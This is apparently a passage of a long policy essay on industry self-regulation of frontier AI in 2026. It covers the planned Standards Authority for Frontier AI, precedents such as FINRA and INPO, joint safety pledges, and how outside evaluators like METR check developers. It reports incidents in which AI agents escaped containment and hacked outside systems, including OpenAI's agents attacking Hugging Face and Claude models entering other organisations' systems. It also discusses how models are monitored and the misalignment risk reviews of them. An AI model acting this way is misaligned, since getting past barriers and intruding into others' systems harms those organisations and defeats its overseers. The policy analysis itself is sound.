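The administration considered setting up such a body itself. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would also supervise the AI body. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, officials circulated a draft executive order. It stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the order also lacked support within the administration. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took a larger role.

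Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that the three companies had been in discussions for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The discussions therefore began before Amodei's essay, so the plan was not just a response to the publicity around it. The companies tentatively call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

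SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also accredit independent auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. Accreditation could matter for the yearly audits that Illinois will require. If the state accepted SAFA's accreditation, the companies under audit would have helped decide who was qualified to audit them.

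The founders have not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, a federal body, already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. It has also had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, and Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported in November that CAISI again had no director. If CAISI remains weak, SAFA could become the main tester of American models almost by default.

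SAFA's reported functions do not include coordinating a slowdown, the part of Hassabis's proposal most relevant to pacing. Stan adds that the companies have not said what enforcement powers SAFA would have. In its planned form, SAFA would make releases more careful without limiting how fast companies develop their next models. In Gan's model, safety requirements of this kind help much less on their own than they would alongside a limit on speed.

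The working group has looked for leaders with credibility in both political parties and among safety researchers. It has discussed Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the independent evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes would bring long experience of testing models from outside AI companies. Christiano's seat on the foundation's board would raise questions about independence.

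### Who would be left out

The founders do not expect SAFA's first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open-weights models, though its standards could apply to them later if their models crossed the threshold. Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's idea but is not among the three founders. SAFA has not decided how other companies could join or how much say they would have.

Leaving out weaker models makes sense for a body concerned with catastrophe, but the companies that write the first rules can shape them around their own products. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. This regulatory capture objection is stronger here than against Anthropic's proposed law, because legislators at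 least have to answer to voters.

In *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October, Vinh Nguyen suggests that SAFA could start with a few AI companies and add members from banking, health care, government laboratories and public-interest groups. These outside members could say publicly that the companies had rejected their advice, or appeal to a government overseer. They would also make it harder for one company to control the body by threatening to leave. SAFA would probably not survive the departure of one of its three founders, whereas FINRA has thousands of members and could lose any one of them.

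### Where the plan stood in early December

The government became more favourable to an industry body in the autumn. The White House accord of 29 September encouraged its signatories to meet regularly to set standards, and Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to implement it. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and used to run the SEC, which supervises FINRA. Nguyen expects Clayton to give an industry body at least implicit approval.

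Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force met on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. One of its members, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system through which companies would warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This system overlaps with SAFA's plans for incident reports, so companies may report the same event twice under different rules.

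The companies had apparently not launched SAFA or named a chief executive by early December. If they keep to their timetable, they may have to write SAFA's rules before they know whether the government will enforce them.

### Three earlier industry bodies

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, with varied results. The table compares SAFA's plans with FINRA and two bodies that companies set up after disasters.

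| | Who belongs | Who checks | Main penalty | Government regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokers that deal with the public, by law | FINRA's examiners | Fines, expulsion from the business | SEC approves its rules |
| INPO (nuclear power) | Every US nuclear operator | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | Insurance costs, pressure from other operators | A separate regulator can close plants |
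| Responsible Care (chemicals, 1990s) | Members of the trade association | Mostly the companies themselves | Almost none | No role in the programme |
| SAFA (planned) | Undecided | Accredited auditors, perhaps SAFA | Not set out | None planned |

FINRA is strong because brokers can't avoid it. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop doing business with the public, while a company that SAFA expelled could keep selling AI. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes that FINRA also licenses individual professionals and monitors daily trading for manipulation. FINRA therefore doesn't have to rely only on firms' own reports.

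Even so, FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement thinks its fines are too low, and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as restricted, it labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, partly because he ran it through an advisory business outside their authority. An AI inspector could similarly miss dangerous work on a company's internal models if it examined only the models the company sells.

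The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most encouraging precedent. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, spend weeks at a plant watching people work, then grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the heads of the utilities learn them at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. Grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance.

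Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how well a nuclear plant is run, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's regulator, also became stricter after the accident. The two worked well together. In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the management of the plant's owner, whose top executives soon left.

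The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because every nuclear utility knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Utilities also had little to lose by helping each other, since most were local monopolies. AI companies are much less exposed to each other's accidents. A catastrophe would hurt them all, but a smaller accident at OpenAI might send customers to Anthropic.

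The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in the United States in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to accept its principles on pollution, accidents and openness, but for years no outsider checked whether they followed them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using government data on toxic emissions from thousands of plants. Members tended to pollute more for their size and industry, and they reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. The paper concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Some companies may have joined to share the programme's good reputation without following its principles.

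The economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found in 2013 that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds, but in a separate study they found that it increased the plants' toxic air pollution by about 16%. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the plant's neighbours. Companies seem to learn quickly from each other how to avoid harming themselves, but to need more pressure to avoid harming other people.

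### What SAFA could take from them

The contrast between accidents and pollution suggests that SAFA would be best at problems that hurt developers directly, such as agents that damage a company's own systems or theft of its models. It would probably do less about misuse, which usually hurts people outside the company, unless it could impose a penalty. The weak safeguards that FAR.AI found at Google and SpaceXAI fit this pattern, since a lack of knowledge about better methods was probably not the main obstacle.

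SAFA's founders could copy INPO's inspections fairly easily. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would see how a company works day to day, as INPO's teams do, and SAFA could require them to grade every company the same way. SAFA should admit companies only after an inspection. If companies could join just by signing, the developers with the worst records would have the most to gain from joining, as in the chemical industry.

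Penalties are harder to impose without government backing. Nuclear operators have to satisfy INPO partly because their insurer demands it, and large customers could play a similar role by refusing to buy models that SAFA had not approved. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could also refuse to sell those models through their cloud services, where many businesses buy AI. But Google would then be deciding whether to sell its competitors' models under rules it had helped to write, which is close to what Gomez calls a cartel and might also be illegal. In the version that stalled in the White House, the SEC would have had the final say, and it does not compete with any of the companies.

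## Joint pledges to governments and whether they were kept

Leading developers have made four sets of joint promises to governments since 2023, and how they have handled them is the best available evidence of how they would treat a new agreement. Three of the four are purely voluntary. The fourth, the European Union's code of practice, is backed by law, and it is the only one Meta refused to sign.

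| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, August 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes, later | No | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | No | Yes | One chapter of three | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

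### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. They promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to share what they learned about risks, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. They also promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws, to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to study AI's risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

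Saenz reports in *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies* that eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, but SpaceXAI never joined.

The commitments had large gaps. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out that they covered only future models more powerful than those already available. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) required a company to mark AI-generated images only if they came from systems it introduced after developing a watermark, so a company that was slow to develop one could put off marking anything. Some commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

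Breaking a commitment carried no penalty of its own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against companies that deceive the public, and a broken public promise can count as deception. But the commission would first have to prove that a company had broken a vaguely worded promise. The Biden White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

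### Scores for the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score what the 16 companies had disclosed about their own conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies that signed first generally did better than those that joined later. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

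The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. A company has good reason not to publish how it guards its most valuable files, and the commitments did not require it to. Some late signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, also had few or no frontier models for the promises to cover. A low score can therefore mean that a company broke its promises, kept them without publishing evidence, or had little to do.

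High scores need the same caution. A year after OpenAI scored highest in the study, its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had promised to test its models and report the results, but a company can do both and still miss the danger. The study is much more useful for showing which promises outsiders can check. They can read a report on a model or look up a reward scheme for finding flaws, but they can't see whether a company would notice a spy copying its weights.

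### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Meta, SpaceXAI and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, among them. Four more joined later, including Nvidia.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would keep the risks below them. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. This is the closest that so many developers have come to jointly promising a pause. But each company would choose its own thresholds and decide whether a model had crossed them, and nobody had the power to inspect or punish the companies.

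The evaluator METR, which keeps a list of published frameworks, counted twelve by the end of 2025. Eight of the 20 signatories, including Mistral and Z.ai, had apparently not kept the simplest promise, which was to publish one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so the commitments may have helped bring about the other nine.

SpaceXAI published a draft on time, but it applied only to unspecified future models. The company said it would finish the document within three months. In May 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that SpaceXAI had missed that deadline. Public attention may have helped, but the company, which had already promised the document twice, didn't publish the final version until August.

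The twelve published frameworks also scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025), which compared them with 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had put a number on the risk it would accept or specified the capabilities at which it would stop development. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

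These scores are lower than those for the White House commitments partly because the two studies measured different things. Wang and her co-authors compared companies with their own promises, while Stelling and her co-authors compared them with what other dangerous industries do. A company that promised little can keep every promise and still manage risk badly.

The Seoul text also allowed for disputes that nobody could settle. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by publishing too little information about its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and publishing it too late. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments. The British government had helped write the text but had no authority to decide whether the company had broken it.

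The promise not to develop a dangerous model is harder to assess. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI paused Astra, so companies sometimes act as the Seoul text would require. But a company that reaches one of its thresholds can also raise it, or change what it has said it will do there, without openly breaking the promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all loosened pledges of this kind.

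### What a law adds to the European code

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many different tasks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Companies that sign this chapter agree to assess these models before release, normally with help from independent evaluators, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

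Meta declined to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. SpaceXAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts would badly harm innovation. Musk has long said that he worries about AI safety, and a developer that trains on huge amounts of text may well find the copyright chapter more expensive to follow. These reasons might explain a choice that otherwise seems odd for a company with such a poor safety record.

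Both companies are still bound by the law despite refusing to sign. Meta has to show in some other way that its models comply, and SpaceXAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. Both can expect more questions from regulators than a full signatory would get. This removes much of the advantage of not signing, at least for companies that want to sell AI in Europe. Companies that stayed out of the Seoul commitments, by contrast, had no obligations.

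The law also lets the AI Office check compliance by demanding documents and testing models itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began only in August 2026, so by December it was too early to tell how strictly the Commission would use them. The AI Office had also promised to be lenient with signatories during the first year.

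For Anthropic, a fine of 3% of revenue would be almost $2 billion at the August rate, compared with a maximum of $3 million under the Illinois law. That would easily exceed the cost of testing a model properly, but it would do much less to deter racing. On Gan's assumptions, falling a month behind two rivals would cost Anthropic about $41 billion, and even a tenth of that would be twice the fine. An order to withdraw from Europe might worry a developer more.

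Legal backing may make it harder for outside researchers to produce independent scores like those for the White House commitments, because companies send their detailed safety reports to the AI Office and need not publish them in full. For example, SpaceXAI's F in the AI Safety Index rests mostly on public documents, and the AI Office may have seen more.

### The White House accord of 2026

Meta evidently did not object to joint promises as such, because Zuckerberg wrote the next one. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he proposed the idea at the dinner, held for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text.

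President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed for their companies, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, although both had joined the three earlier pledges.

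The accord has four layers, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

| Layer | What each company should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | How much danger is too much |
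| Internal checks | Empower a team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can delay a release |
| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who counts as independent, and how much they may see |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive all the reports and make sure the company acts on them | What happens if the chief executive disagrees |

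The first layer covers training as well as release, which matters because the worst accidents of 2026 happened during tests of unreleased models. Anthropic alone has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. But the leading developers already had such controls. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face after getting past an internal barrier meant to keep it off the web.

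The second layer addresses a problem that became public on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI already had people who saw the danger, so merely requiring it to have them would have changed nothing. The word "empower" in the accord could matter a great deal, but each company decides what it means.

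An outside auditor is more likely to be heard, because the board also receives the auditor's report. But none of the four layers requires publishing that report, so the public could learn less from the accord than from the 2023 commitments, which included public reports on new models.

A board committee is weakest at companies with a controlling founder. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. OpenAI has had a separate board safety committee since 2024 that could delay a launch, but the company had the year's most serious accident.

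### Why both camps could sign

The accord required little of Anthropic and offered something it had asked for. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had promised outside evaluators, and he wanted every other developer to have them too. The accord also raises the possibility of turning its four steps into "laws and regulations" over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If Anthropic had refused to sign, it would have been left outside the main government agreement on AI safety, after months of conflict with the president who hosted it.

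Accelerationist companies got an agreement without a regulator. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed the White House's earlier plan for a regulator, and under the accord no official can delay a model or inspect a company. Nvidia gave up the least, because the controls apply to developers that train and deploy frontier models, and most of its revenue comes from chips. All six companies also had reason to show voters some action on AI safety five weeks before the midterm elections.

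The signatories didn't have to agree on what the accord was for. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" and that how to deal with the risks was still under discussion, while Basu reported that David Sacks treated the job as done. As with the employees' statement in July, this made the accord easy to sign, but it also means we can learn little from the signatures about which companies would accept a stricter version.

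### First step or substitute for regulation

Zuckerberg also called the accord a start, and that view is reasonable. Meta had refused the European code and SpaceXAI had never made the 2023 commitments, yet both have now promised to let an independent auditor assess their controls. Congress is at an impasse, so without the accord there would probably have been no federal agreement in September. If auditors gain experience under the accord, legislators could later base a law on methods that have already worked.

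The 2023 commitments and the Seoul frameworks established that a developer should publish how it tests for catastrophic risks, and California and New York later made this compulsory for the largest companies. This supports the argument that voluntary steps can prepare the way for legislation. But the federal "binding obligations" that the Biden White House expected in 2023 had not appeared three years later. The House's task force had suggested some AI legislation, but on the day of the signing Speaker Mike Johnson described its ideas as "rendered obsolete" by new technology, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

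Critics mainly objected that a company could ignore the accord without consequences, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that the document contained none. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but safety advocates replied that this did not make it enforceable. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the harm to the public.

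The accord might still have some indirect legal force. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making seriously misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A company that wrote the four layers into its framework could therefore be fined if it lied about them. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and plaintiffs in such cases could cite a signed promise to stop models from hacking as evidence of what a careful developer should do. The FTC could also treat a false claim of compliance as deception, but Duball points out that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with AI misuse.

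The accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI. A company could build all four layers and still train its next AI model as fast as its chips allow, and Gan's model suggests that the incentive to race would be unchanged. Competition also makes it harder for an internal team to get a fault fixed, because the team has to persuade the company to spend time on it, and each week of delay hurts the company more when a rival is close.

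### What the signatories had done by December

The original accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the government's AI task force met all six companies, and the White House published the first deadlines that evening. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

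The dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, which would have been hard in October, but they don't measure how well a company does the work. Each company will write its own minimum standards, a weakness the Seoul frameworks also had, so a developer that sets them low can meet the January deadline more easily than one that takes them seriously.

Some companies have to change much more than others. Anthropic was already working with embedded evaluators in November. SpaceXAI had no visible safety team in the summer, so forming one by New Year would be a real improvement, and outsiders could probably tell whether it had.

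*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then release its next model before the auditor had examined it.

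## Checking that the others comply

A developer that has agreed to slow down can't tell from its rivals' products whether they have slowed down too. What it would need to see depends on the promise:

| Promise | What an inspector would have to see | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | All the results, including any the company left out of its report | The published report, and the model itself once it is on sale |
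| Keep safeguards in place | Every route by which people and AI agents reach the model | The safeguards on the public product |
| Limit the compute spent on research | What each group of chips is doing, and for how long | Rough totals, from purchases, buildings and electricity use |
| Limit the speed of progress | Test scores of internal models over time | Test scores of released models |
| Hold back internal models | A full list of trained models, and what staff use them for | Whatever the company or its staff disclose |

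Safeguards are the easiest thing for outsiders to check, because outsiders can attack a released model, as FAR.AI did. But they can test only the platforms they can use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Attacks on the public product would not have revealed the gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report in August.

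Asking a company directly may not help much. In August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers, the closed environments they are meant to stay in. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, he complained that Anthropic had not answered that question or released the logs he wanted (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

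### Resident evaluators

Amodei called resident evaluators the key step for making promises about pace verifiable. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to staff. They could in principle examine everything in the middle column of the table, but AI companies often restrict their most sensitive research to the few employees who need it, so evaluators with "employee-like" access could still miss a lot.

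Preparing for outside scrutiny can itself reveal problems. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic found transcripts that an earlier search for security incidents had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that they revealed a fourth case, from January, in which a Claude model had entered another organisation's systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, but found no further cases as serious. No team of people could read that many transcripts, so resident evaluators will need AI to search a company's records, and it may well be the company's own AI.

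Anthropic had made progress on its promise by December. On 18 September it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first resident evaluator. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI seems to have moved more slowly. Huo (2026) found in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators, but by early December OpenAI had apparently not announced a resident team.

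The evaluators' independence is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

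METR has since published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, so the ties between them have not obviously made it lenient. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access when the findings mattered most, whereas a bank cannot remove its government supervisor.

Accenture has a different conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The pooled or government funding that Anthropic prefers does not exist yet. Anthropic wrote in its October update that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, and Accenture hardly meets that standard.

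A coalition would also need evaluators whom several rivals trust. METR set a precedent with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside AI companies might start operating without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Meta's participation is encouraging, since its chief executive opposed a government regulator. But the study lasted a month, and METR did not ask any company to slow down.

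Resident evaluators see more secrets, including unreleased models, training methods and plans, than any other kind of inspector. If the same organisation worked inside four rivals, a spy could steal from all four by breaking into that organisation. METR had security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody accessed anything sensitive.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before the company promised anyone a place to work in its offices. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but mostly because of evidence from elsewhere. It found that Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

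The October review dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, because METR had agreed to the review before the new terms of access. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, a reason that will weaken as the models improve, and much less on Anthropic's training or safeguards.

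The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Seeing examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

For its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had far more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and saw internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over those eleven weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of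 AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, an index combining scores on many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

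Those ranges would be a problem for any agreement on pace. Suppose the members had capped progress at 1.5 times the earlier rate. METR's best estimate would put Anthropic well over the cap, but Anthropic could point to the bottom of the interval and say it had complied. The members would have to agree in advance on who gets the benefit of the doubt, and developers that expected to be near the limit would disagree with those that didn't.

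Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report let METR correct the public record. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but more reassuring than the company's own figures.

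The difference mattered because of Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It may have been about to do so anyway, but a developer has less reason to delay such an announcement when it knows an outsider has seen the same numbers.

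All of this evidence comes from a company that chose to cooperate. After a 2025 review, METR warned that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

### What redaction hid

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November study, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in cuts "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

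Members of a coalition to slow down would also worry about rivals copying their methods. If OpenAI and Google had read exactly how Anthropic doubled its pace, they might have done the same. But METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, and conclusions are mostly what rivals need to tell whether a member has kept a promise.

But they have to take METR's word for it. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might interpret it differently but can't see it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the redactions were worth accepting to get the report at all, but regrets losing the analysis of possible bottlenecks and wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A coalition could instead let each member choose some of the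 evaluators who inspect the others, and the evaluators would keep what they saw confidential. OpenAI would probably trust an evaluator it had picked more than one Anthropic had invited.

### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it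 safe.

Holding back a model protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it also makes an agreement on pace harder to check, because a company that has stopped developing and a company that is racing in secret both release nothing. The hidden model can also help build its successor, so a developer could keep a promise to space out its releases while progressing faster than before. If progress doubles in speed, a company that releases its models six months after finishing them is hiding what used to be a year's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, delays like this make it more tempting to break away.

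Anthropic's figures show that a developer's public models can give a misleading picture of its progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its usual rate. That is hard to argue once the internal models are included, and the latest ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. One internal model in Anthropic's August report, known only as Model 2, was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it.

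Coalition members could agree to register every model above a certain size when training begins, and to let evaluators test each member's strongest model every month, whether or not the company plans to sell it. A company could still hide a model from its evaluators, but hundreds of employees who used it would have to keep it secret.

### Audits, reports and staff

Ordinary audits are less intrusive than resident evaluators. An auditor compares a company's records with the company's own written rules, as the Illinois law will require each year. This can expose a test the company skipped or a safeguard it never installed, and it reveals few technical secrets. But an auditor who visits once a year could miss an entire model, and would have no reason to object to a fast pace unless the company's rules limited it.

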